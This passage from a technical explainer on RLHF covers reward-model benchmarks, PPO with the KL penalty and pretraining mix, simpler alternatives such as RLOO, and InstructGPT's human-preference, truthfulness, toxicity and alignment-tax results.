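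Other reward models can represent cycles directly. The one in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) scores two responses as a pair. The only requirement is that swapping them reverses the score's sign. The paper tests the model on artificial cycles built from existing ratings, for example by ranking A over B for honesty and B over C for helpfulness. This test shows that the model can learn a cycle, but not that people's preferences contain many. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) separates preferences into a part that an ordinary score can express and a cyclic part. But a cycle has no best response for reinforcement learning to aim at, so these models also need a different training objective.

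Consistent bias is probably a more serious problem for a single score than cycles, which at least leave a detectable misfit. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* points out that a consistent bias, such as a habitual preference for familiar formats or concise answers, satisfies the condition on loops and fits the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. The reward model then includes the bias in its scores, and no measure of fit will reveal it.

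### Does an accurate reward model train a better policy?

Developers usually compare reward models by their accuracy on a benchmark. The first widely used one, *RewardBench* (2024), pairs each prompt with a better and a worse response, and covers chat, reasoning and safety. However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse policies.

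*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench with 1,865 prompts. Most tasks have one correct response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. About 70% of the prompts are real user requests that had not appeared in earlier tests. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The best model in the published table, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% but scored 66.3% on precise instructions such as answering without the letter "u". It is a Bradley–Terry model, so assuming that each response has a single score doesn't prevent high accuracy, at least on questions that mostly have a correct answer.

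One part of the benchmark tests how a reward model scores several correct answers to the same question, which InstructGPT's reward model could not learn from ties. For example, a request to name a colour of the rainbow has seven correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores all of them above every wrong answer and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. Otherwise, reinforcement learning might do more to make a policy always answer "green" than to make it answer correctly.

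Malik and colleagues then checked whether benchmark scores predict how useful a reward model is. They first tried best-of-n sampling, in which a language model generates several responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Across 113 reward models, each choosing among 16 responses, benchmark scores correlated strongly (0.87) with performance on seven sets of tasks.

The results were different when the researchers used PPO to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Very weak reward models gave worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good ones. Performance fell sharply when the reward model came from a different line of models than the policy, even if it was among the top scorers. Training the reward model on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO also hurt performance. The researchers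 therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. InstructGPT was consistent with this advice, since its reward model and policies all descended from GPT-3.

One reason for the difference is that best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. If a policy gives a good answer with probability $p$ and otherwise gives a bad one, the expected update towards the good answer is proportional to $p(1-p)$ times the difference between their scores. A reward model that scores the two answers 0.01 apart therefore produces an update a hundredth the size of one from a model that scores them 1 apart, although both models rank the answers correctly.

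Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, turned this into a general result. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores over the responses that a policy is likely to give:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power $-1/3$, so reducing the variance a thousandfold raises the minimum time tenfold. Multiplying every score by a constant would increase the variance, but the problem remains when reward models use the same overall scale. A reward model may score sensible text far above nonsense while giving almost the same score to everything the policy is likely to write. Another policy that tends to write different text might learn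 quickly from the same reward model.

The main experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a separate, strong reward model in place of human judges, with that model's score treated as the true reward. The team trained five ordinary reward models on the strong model's labels. They also made an artificial one that ranked every pair correctly but had much smaller gaps between its scores. The ordinary models correctly ranked only 59–66% of pairs of the policy's own responses, yet they raised the true reward faster than the artificial one did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, some even did better than training on the true reward itself. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the ordinary models and could start to fall.

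After one pass, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. Only a handful of reward models were tested, and one was perfectly accurate but deliberately handicapped, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general, as Razin and colleagues acknowledge. Variance and accuracy combined predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. Among four public reward models in a further experiment, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was inaccurate and these gains did not carry over to the true reward. Accuracy also let policies reach a given true reward with less KL divergence from their starting point. For best-of-n sampling, where the gaps between scores don't matter, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

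Some of the reward model's mistakes can even help training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified policy that can give an excellent response, a mediocre one or many bad ones. In the paper's simulation, the true rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1. Training pushes the policy towards each response in proportion to that response's probability times its advantage over the policy's average reward. If the policy starts with a probability of 0.1 for the mediocre response and 0.001 for the excellent one, the initial push towards the mediocre response is about 89 times stronger. The policy then comes to favour the mediocre response and can stay stuck on it for a very long time. A reward model that wrongly scored the mediocre response at −1 would prevent this. Other mistakes, such as misscoring a response the policy hardly ever gives, make almost no difference.

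The researchers used this analysis to design a better accuracy measure. It ignores a wrong ranking if all the rejected responses score below the policy's current average, since training won't favour them. They then trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The new measure usually predicted improvement better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlation with improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The study again used a stronger reward model instead of human judges, and the policies had at most 3 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems.

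*R-Align* (2026) describes a more dramatic case involving two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their judgements. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B performed about equally well on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. The researchers used each to train the same eight-billion-parameter policy, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. With Qwen3-14B, the policy kept improving on tests of general knowledge, science, programming and instruction-following, but with RRM-32B its average score on those tests collapsed. Neither the benchmarks nor the rising reward revealed the collapse, which the researchers saw only because they kept testing the policy itself.

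## Policy optimisation: PPO, the KL penalty and pretraining text

InstructGPT's third stage uses customers' prompts and the trained reward model, and needs no new labels. Ouyang and colleagues call the set-up a bandit environment because each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward.

Four networks take part, and training changes two of them:

| Network | What it does | Starting point | Does training change it? | Parameters, largest InstructGPT |
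|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes responses | GPT-3 after two epochs on demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text | Yes | 175 billion |
| Reference policy | Supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | The same model | No | 175 billion |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | The second stage | No | 6 billion |
| Value network | Predicts the reward still to come, given part of a response | The reward model | Yes | 6 billion |

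### One training step

Each step begins with a customer's prompt. The policy generates a response one token at a time, sampling each token with the probability the policy assigns to it (a temperature of 1). The reward model then scores the finished response.

The reference policy then reads the same response and assigns its own probability to each token. For token $y_t$, the program subtracts a penalty from the reward:

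$$\beta\,\big[\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big]$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before $y_t$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Every token receives a penalty, but only the last one also receives the reward model's score. If the policy gives a token a lower probability than the reference policy does, the penalty is negative and slightly increases the reward. But the total penalty, averaged over the policy's own responses, is $\beta$ times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

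Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) illustrates the KL penalty with GPT-2, using "usually" as the prompt and ", he would" as the response. The log-probabilities and the score of 0.4 in the table below come from that example. The $\beta$ of 0.02 is from InstructGPT, and the value network's predictions are invented.

| Token | Log-probability, reference | Log-probability, policy | Difference | Reward | Predicted value | Advantage |
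|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| , | −3.32 | −3.65 | −0.33 | 0.007 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| he | −5.00 | −5.04 | −0.04 | 0.001 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| would | −3.87 | −3.23 | +0.64 | 0.387 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The last column shows how much better things turned out than the value network predicted before each token. PPO usually calculates this advantage with a method called generalised advantage estimation. If $R_t$ is the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ is the prediction just before it, the surprise at that token is

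$$\delta_t=R_t+V_{t+1}-V_t$$

and the advantage adds up the surprises from that token onwards, giving later ones less weight:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The table uses $\lambda=0.95$, so the comma's advantage is $0.057+0.95\times0.151+0.95^2\times0.087\approx0.28$. With $\lambda=1$, the advantage would be the reward that followed minus the prediction. A lower $\lambda$ relies more on the network's later predictions, which makes the estimate less noisy but more affected by errors in those predictions.

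All three advantages are positive because the response scored better than the value network predicted, so PPO will make all three tokens more likely. It will reinforce the comma most, although the reward model's score doesn't distinguish the comma from the other tokens. The value network almost entirely determines how credit is divided between tokens. It is also trained at each step to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

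### The clipped update

The simplest way to use the advantages is to raise the probability of each token in proportion to its advantage, or lower it if the advantage is negative. But generating responses is slow, so PPO makes several updates from each batch. After the first update, the responses come from a slightly outdated policy. PPO tracks the change with the ratio of each token's current probability to its probability when the policy wrote the response:

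$$\rho_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

It then maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

where the clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used $\varepsilon=0.2$, so the range was 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose that a token has an advantage of +2 and is now 1.3 times as likely as it was. Without clipping, the objective would be 2.6. With clipping it is 2.4, and it stays at 2.4 however much likelier the token becomes, so this token no longer pushes the policy further. The rule works differently when an update has moved a token in the wrong direction:

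| Ratio | Advantage | Unclipped | Clipped | Objective | Effect on this token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | +2 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | No further push |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Push up |
| 1.3 | −2 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Push down |
| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | No further push |

Clipping therefore stops an update from going too far in the direction the advantage indicates, but still lets PPO correct mistakes. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as a low-compute approximation to a trust region, which limits how far the policy can move in one update. Clipping doesn't enforce this limit strictly, because updates for other tokens change the same parameters and can still push a ratio past 1.2.

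*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO, compared versions of the algorithm on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and the best result scored 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best version that instead penalised the KL divergence from the previous policy averaged 0.74. Without any limit, the average was −0.39, because training on one task produced a policy much worse than a random one.

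Clipping and InstructGPT's KL penalty both limit how far the policy moves, but they measure that movement from different starting points. Clipping compares the policy with itself at the start of the current batch, so the policy could drift a long way in small steps over many batches without much clipping. The KL penalty counts all the drift since reinforcement learning began, because it compares the policy with a frozen reference policy.

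### The full objective and the pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues write the objective of the third stage as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\ln\pi(z)\big]$$

The first expectation is over customers' prompts $x$ and the policy's responses $y$. It contains the reward model's score $r_\theta$ and the KL penalty, written here for the whole response. The second expectation is over passages $z$ from GPT-3's original training data. It is the pretraining objective, weighted by the coefficient $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0$ the method is plain PPO, and with $\gamma=27.8$ it is PPO-ptx, the version that OpenAI called InstructGPT.

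OpenAI added the pretraining term because plain PPO made the model worse at several public language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. The KL penalty gives little protection against this because it measures drift only on responses to customers' prompts, so the policy can change a great deal on other kinds of text without penalty. The pretraining term trains the policy directly on that other text.

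For each update, the program computes two gradients (directions in which to adjust the parameters), one from PPO and one from predicting pretraining text. It multiplies the second by 27.8, adds it to the first and uses the sum to adjust the policy. Training used eight pretraining passages for every response, which doubled the training time. With only four, the model often got steadily worse at predicting pretraining text during training. With 32, labellers' ratings looked better in preliminary tests, but training took several times as long.

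On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a $\gamma$ of at least 20 recovered the lost performance on the two tasks the researchers used for tuning, but larger values reduced the reward. Labellers' ratings hardly depended on the exact value.

### How much drift a coefficient of 0.02 allows

With $\beta=0.02$, the KL penalty subtracts one unit of reward from a response that has become 50 nats more likely than under the reference policy, since $0.02\times50=1$. Fifty nats is a factor of $e^{50}$, or about $5\times10^{21}$. Long responses reach this easily, because each token in a 100-token response needs to be only 1.65 times as likely on average. To offset the penalty, the response must score one unit higher, a gap at which the reward model predicts it would be preferred 73% of the time.

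It is possible to work out exactly which policy would be best under the reward and the KL penalty, leaving out the pretraining term. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short version of the proof. For a single prompt, the objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Now define a new policy by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and dividing by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

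$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of this policy:

$$r(y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\ln Z$$

Substituting this into the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the best possible policy. (Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses the same formula to train without a separate reward model.)

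The formula shows how weak a coefficient of 0.02 is. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, the reference policy is equally likely to give either, and the reward model scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.9. This gap means labellers would choose A about 52.5% of the time. But the ideal policy makes A $e^{0.1/0.02}=e^5\approx148$ times as likely as B, so it would give A 99.3% of the time. With $\beta=1$, it would give A 52.5% of the time, matching the labellers. Similarly, at 0.02, a response that starts out a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely if it scores just 0.28 higher, even if the higher score is only a reward-model error.

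As $\beta$ approaches zero, the ideal policy always gives the highest-scoring response. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of training methods, calls this "preference collapse" because the policy ignores what a minority of people prefer.

InstructGPT probably stopped far short of its ideal policy. PPO learns only from responses that the policy writes, and InstructGPT's training used 256,000 responses to about 31,000 prompts, or roughly eight per prompt. A response with a one-in-a-million chance will almost never appear in eight attempts, so the policy can move towards it only indirectly, by learning from similar responses. The length of training therefore also limits how far the policy drifts. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), explicit KL penalties often make little difference in practice compared with stopping training when the divergence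 reaches a chosen level.

Ziegler and colleagues had adjusted the penalty coefficient, $\beta$, to hold the divergence near a target. As Hugging Face describes their code, $\beta$ started at 0.15, rose when the divergence went above 6 nats and fell when it dropped below. InstructGPT keeps the coefficient fixed, so the policy can drift further as long as the added reward exceeds the added penalty. Labellers rated its outputs highest when the coefficient was about 0.01 to 0.02, and poorly when it was 0 or 2.

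### The penalty as Bayesian updating

The formula for $\pi^*$ has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the third stage should be understood this way. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ is the strength of the evidence, and the ideal policy is the posterior. Training adjusts the network to match this posterior as closely as possible, a standard technique called variational inference.

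In one of their examples, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy is the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. If one text has a 90% chance of being inoffensive and another has a 30% chance, the first becomes three times as likely relative to the second as it was under the original model. Texts that are equally likely to be inoffensive keep their original relative probabilities.

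Under the same Bayesian reading, InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02 counts the evidence 50 times, because dividing the reward by 0.02 multiplies it by 50. In the example, the factor of three becomes $3^{50}$, or about $7\times10^{23}$, as if 50 independent judges had agreed. But InstructGPT had one reward model, and most of the comparisons it was trained on were each ranked by only one labeller. The full update would be far too confident, although limited training kept the policy from completing it.

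Korbak and colleagues also use the Bayesian view to explain why the KL penalty is necessary even with a perfect reward. Without it, the policy that maximises reward produces only the highest-scoring text, or a few texts that tie. Exploring more thoroughly or learning a more accurate reward would not help, because nothing in the objective favours variety. This is a problem for requests such as writing a story, where users don't want the same answer every time, even if it is a good one.

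They also question whether reinforcement learning is a good framework for language models at all. They point out that reward maximisation without a KL term causes models to degenerate, while methods that aim for a target distribution without reinforcement learning can do about as well as RLHF. They usefully distinguish between choosing the wrong target and not getting close enough to the right one. A biased reward model is a problem with the target, so a better optimiser would only reproduce the bias more faithfully.

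The theory has gaps, which the paper acknowledges. It gives little guidance on settings such as $\beta$, which Ouyang and colleagues had to find by trial and error. It also doesn't explain why the average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence in experiments at Anthropic. The formula for the ideal policy omits InstructGPT's pretraining term, which affects the same parameters.

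### Settings, and what happened when others rebuilt the method

PPO has many settings, and small differences in code can matter as much as the choice of settings. The most detailed public reconstruction is by Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They repeated Stiennon and colleagues' work on summarising Reddit posts, using the public Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and four random seeds for each size. Their settings differ from InstructGPT's in several ways:

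| Setting | InstructGPT | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes (responses) | 256,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Passes through the prompts | About 8 | About 8.6 |
| Responses per batch | 512 | 512 |
| Updates per batch | 8, each on a different 64 responses | 4, each on all 512 |
| KL coefficient $\beta$ | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Clip range $\varepsilon$ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Sampling temperature | 1 | 0.7 |
| Pretraining coefficient $\gamma$ | 27.8 | None |

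InstructGPT's 500 batches gave about 4,000 updates, with each response used in only one update (a single inner epoch, in PPO terms). For the largest model, this stage took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, about 12 times as much as supervised fine-tuning but under 2% of pretraining. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model for more than 256,000 episodes didn't help.

PPO training was sensitive to the learning rate. For the two smaller models, Ouyang and colleagues tried values from $2.55\times10^{-6}$ to $2.55\times10^{-5}$, and every plain PPO run above $8.05\times10^{-6}$ diverged (training broke down). Adding pretraining text made training less sensitive to the rate. For the largest model, they were able to test only two values. They chose the final models by labellers' ratings.

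When Hugging Face rebuilt the TensorFlow code from Ziegler and colleagues' 2019 experiments in PyTorch, another software library, the same optimiser setting produced much larger updates at the start of training. Both versions used Adam, the usual algorithm for turning gradients into updates. Adam divides each update by a measure of recent gradient sizes plus a small constant, which prevents division by nearly zero. The updates differed because the two libraries apply this constant slightly differently.

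The team compared the PyTorch and TensorFlow versions on the same recorded responses. After two epochs, approximate KL divergence from the initial policy was about six times as large with the PyTorch version. Clipping affected 2.0% of its ratios, compared with 0.46% for TensorFlow, and its largest ratio was 1.81, compared with 1.23. When the team rewrote PyTorch's Adam to match TensorFlow's, the differences nearly disappeared. The smallest GPT-2 performed about the same with either version, but with the largest, one run reached a divergence of 17.5 nats. Even without an ordinary coding error, a developer who copied every published setting would still have trained a different model.

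Dropout and mishandled sampling temperature can also distort the probabilities in PPO's formulas. OpenAI used dropout for InstructGPT's supervised baseline, but Huang and colleagues turned it off throughout. With dropout on, the same policy gives the same token a different probability each time, so PPO's ratio of new to old probabilities isn't 1 even before the first update, and the KL penalty includes random noise. In an informal test where Hugging Face forgot to adjust the probabilities for the sampling temperature, the KL divergence rose too fast and performance fell.

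The reward model learns to give a meaningful score only at the special token that marks the end of a text. Huang and colleagues found that its outputs at other positions were almost always negative and had no valid interpretation. If a summary reached the length limit without an end token, they gave it a fixed reward of −1. They also warn against the common practice of padding short examples in a batch with the end token. Training ignores padding, so it would also ignore the real end tokens, and the model would never learn to stop.

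With these details, the method worked well for larger models. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the one-billion-parameter runs failed. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85 nats, so the KL penalty reduced their reward by roughly 2.5 and 4.25 units, yet they still achieved a higher total reward than the other runs. GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and many consisted of words run together without spaces.

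PPO raised the objective in these runs, so the reward model is the more likely cause of the failure. At this size, the reward models agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40% of the time, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger sizes. As in *R-Align*, the reward rose despite the failure. Hugging Face also saw the reward rise on summarisation while the outputs were clearly poor. The team left the task out of its reproduction because training was slow and brittle.

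### The case for simpler methods

These difficulties led some researchers to question whether PPO is worth using. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue in *Back to Basics* that it solves a problem RLHF mostly doesn't have. PPO's designers wanted to train agents from scratch, when updates are noisy and a bad one can ruin the policy. A fine-tuned language model already writes sensible text and gives nearly all of its probability to a few tokens at each step, so its updates should be much less erratic.

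They propose going back to REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992. It treats the whole response as one action and needs no value network. If $R$ is the response's reward after the KL penalty and $b$ is a baseline, such as the average reward so far, each update follows

$$(R-b)\,\nabla\ln\pi(y\mid x)$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient. In words, the update makes a response more likely if it did better than the baseline and less likely if it did worse. A variant called REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and compares each with the average of the others. If four responses earn 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and −0.6, the first has a baseline of 0.07 and an advantage of 0.93, while the last has a baseline of 0.6 and an advantage of −1.2. RLOO needs three networks instead of four, but it has to generate more responses per prompt. GRPO, a popular later method, also compares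 responses within a group.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested PPO's parts separately on a seven-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward was highest with $\lambda=1$, which uses the full reward that followed each token. It fell steadily as $\lambda$ decreased and the value network's predictions counted for more. Removing clipping made no meaningful difference. Across all their models and datasets, clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average. The basic policy gradient's win rates were 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's. RLOO also outperformed PPO.

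These results don't contradict the robot experiments, where clipping was essential, because those policies started from random parameters and PPO made several passes over each batch. InstructGPT is much closer to the setting in *Back to Basics*, since it started from a capable model and used each response once. Every ratio is exactly 1 for the first of the eight updates in a batch, so clipping could matter only in the other seven, after earlier updates had moved the policy.

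The case against PPO is weaker than the win rates suggest. A poorly tuned PPO is easy to beat, and the Adam problem shows how hard it is to know whether an implementation is fair. The tests of $\lambda$ and clipping measured the learned reward, which can rise while responses get worse. OpenAI's runs diverged at high learning rates even with clipping, so a strong starting model doesn't guarantee stability. But the value network and the clipped objective look optional. REINFORCE and RLOO use the same reward model and KL penalty as PPO, so all three have the same optimal policy, and errors in the reward model's scores distort it in the same way.

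## What InstructGPT gained and what it lost

A policy's reward can rise while its answers get worse, so OpenAI relied mainly on people to judge InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Labellers compared each model's response with one from the 175-billion-parameter supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which served as the baseline because it performed near the middle of the group. As in training, they also rated each response and answered yes-or-no questions about it.

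| Opponent of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT (same size) | Labellers preferred InstructGPT |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 85% (±3) |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt (worked examples before the instruction) | 71% (±4) |
| SFT model | 73% (±2) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN | 78% (±4) |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0 | 79% (±4) |

Labellers even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT's responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For these customers' requests, training on human feedback improved the responses more than making the model over 100 times larger did.

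The gains carried over to some conditions outside training. Held-out labellers, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the training labellers did. Results were also similar on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, though the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse there. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, although training included very few such prompts. The evidence for these abilities is a handful of chosen examples, and the model failed on some of them. When asked in Swedish for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote the story mostly in English.

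### How fair the comparison was

To find a few-shot prompt for GPT-3, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for their two best prefixes, and the team used the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. The team also used reward-model scores to select the SFT model and the versions of GPT-3 trained on FLAN and T0. For InstructGPT, they picked the training runs that labellers rated highest.

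InstructGPT had an advantage because human ratings both helped to select it and decided the result, while its rivals were selected using a reward model that predicted labellers' choices only about 72% of the time. Labellers might have preferred a different prefix or checkpoint for those rivals. The effect is probably small compared with an 85% preference rate, but it matters more in the closer comparisons.

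The few-shot result also suggests that a good part of the improvement over GPT-3 didn't require training. InstructGPT's 85% win rate against GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 1.7 on the Bradley–Terry scale, and its 71% win rate against few-shot GPT-3 corresponds to a gap of 0.9, so the few-shot prefix closed about half the distance. This is a rough estimate, because the win rates don't fit a single scale very well. Labellers preferred the SFT model to the FLAN model about 70% of the time, and InstructGPT to the SFT model 73% of the time. Together, these rates imply that labellers would prefer InstructGPT to FLAN 87% of the time, but the measured figure was 78%.

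The 73% is the best evidence that comparisons and reinforcement learning added something to imitation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of PPO because PPO started from a different, more lightly fine-tuned model.

A harder problem is that labellers stood in for users. A response could match a labeller's guess about what the user wanted and still be useless to that user. The held-out labellers' ratings make it unlikely that InstructGPT had only learned the tastes of particular individuals. But these labellers came from the same two suppliers, so we can't tell from their ratings how a wider public would have judged it.

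### Truthfulness, toxicity and bias

Labellers checked for invented facts on closed-domain tasks, such as summarisation, where a response should use only information in the prompt. InstructGPT made something up in 21% of its responses and GPT-3 in 41%. InstructGPT also obeyed explicit limits more often, such as a maximum number of paragraphs. It was still unreliable when given several constraints at once, and it could accept a false premise, as when it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating and offered several theories.

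The evidence from TruthfulQA is less clear. Its 817 short questions invite common misconceptions, such as the belief that coughing can stop a heart attack. Ouyang and colleagues report in their introduction that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in their results section they call the improvement in human ratings small, though significant. The smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than the GPT-3 of the same size. Automatic scoring shows a much bigger improvement for the largest model, from 25% to 69%, but Ouyang and colleagues concede in their acknowledgements that this scoring overstated the gains from PPO.

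A model can also be truthful by declining to answer. When the prompt added worked examples and told models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, automatic scoring rated 85% of the SFT model's answers as true but only 21% as both true and informative. Plain PPO scored 94% and 59%, and InstructGPT scored 61% and 32%. This gap suggests that mixing pretraining text into InstructGPT's third stage made its answers less truthful. Ouyang and colleagues warn that this text may bring back bad behaviour that it contains, and misconceptions are common on the internet.

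For toxicity, the models continued sentences from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings that range from harmless to offensive. Perspective, a public scoring service, rated the results. These are the average scores for the 175-billion-parameter models (higher is more toxic):

| Instruction | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
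| Be polite, respectful and unbiased | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Be as biased and offensive as possible | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |

InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, about as toxic with no such instruction, and much more toxic when asked to be offensive. Labellers who read responses to 1,729 of the prompts confirmed the first two results. The simplest explanation is that InstructGPT had become better at following instructions, including bad ones. That fits its training, in which labellers put helpfulness first. Labellers rated the SFT model the least toxic, but they also found its continuations the least plausible, perhaps because some were very short or broken.

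InstructGPT showed no improvement over GPT-3 on bias. Two tests used pairs of sentences that differed in one detail, such as whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and measured how evenly the model divided its probability between them. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit, and complete certainty has 0. On CrowS-Pairs, GPT-3 averaged 0.410 bits and InstructGPT 0.413. When the prompt asked for respectful language, GPT-3's average fell to 0.362 and InstructGPT's to 0.243, roughly equivalent to giving the favoured sentence 93% and 96% of the probability. By this measure, InstructGPT was more biased than GPT-3 with that prompt. But entropy doesn't show which sentence a model favours, so a model that firmly avoided stereotypes would also score badly.

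### The alignment tax

The models also got worse at some tasks. Researchers call this the alignment tax, and it matters partly because a developer may prefer an unaligned model if it is more capable. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) defines the loss as the average score on a set of general tests before alignment minus the average afterwards:

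$$F(\pi)=C(\pi_{\text{ref}})-C(\pi)$$

Ouyang and colleagues ran each test without worked examples (zero-shot) and with them (few-shot). SQuADv2 contains questions about passages, including some that can't be answered from the passage. DROP requires counting, sorting or simple arithmetic on facts in a passage. The table below gives results for the 175-billion-parameter models on a scale from 0 to 100. The last two rows average eight tasks: the three shown, plus tests of common sense, pronouns, logical inference, sentiment and conversational question answering.

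| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx (InstructGPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, zero-shot | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, zero-shot | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, zero-shot | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Average of eight tasks, zero-shot | 58.9 | 55.5 | 52.6 | 57.7 |
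| Average of eight tasks, few-shot | 63.1 | 62.6 | 56.1 | 64.8 |

By the formula above, plain PPO has a tax of 6.4 points zero-shot and 7.0 few-shot. Adding pretraining text reduces the zero-shot tax to 1.2 points and turns the few-shot tax into a gain of 1.6. InstructGPT is still worse than GPT-3 at translation and DROP, which the average does not show.

Much of the zero-shot loss on DROP is already present in the SFT model, which scores 15.8 compared with GPT-3's 27.5. But with four worked passages in the prompt, the SFT model scores slightly higher than GPT-3. Supervised fine-tuning therefore probably left the ability to reason about a passage intact, but it may have changed how the model phrases its answers. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's words that are in the correct answer with the share of the correct answer's words that the model gives. If the correct answer is "25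 to 44", a model that replies "The second largest age group was 25 to 44" gives all three correct words but adds six others, so it gets about half marks.

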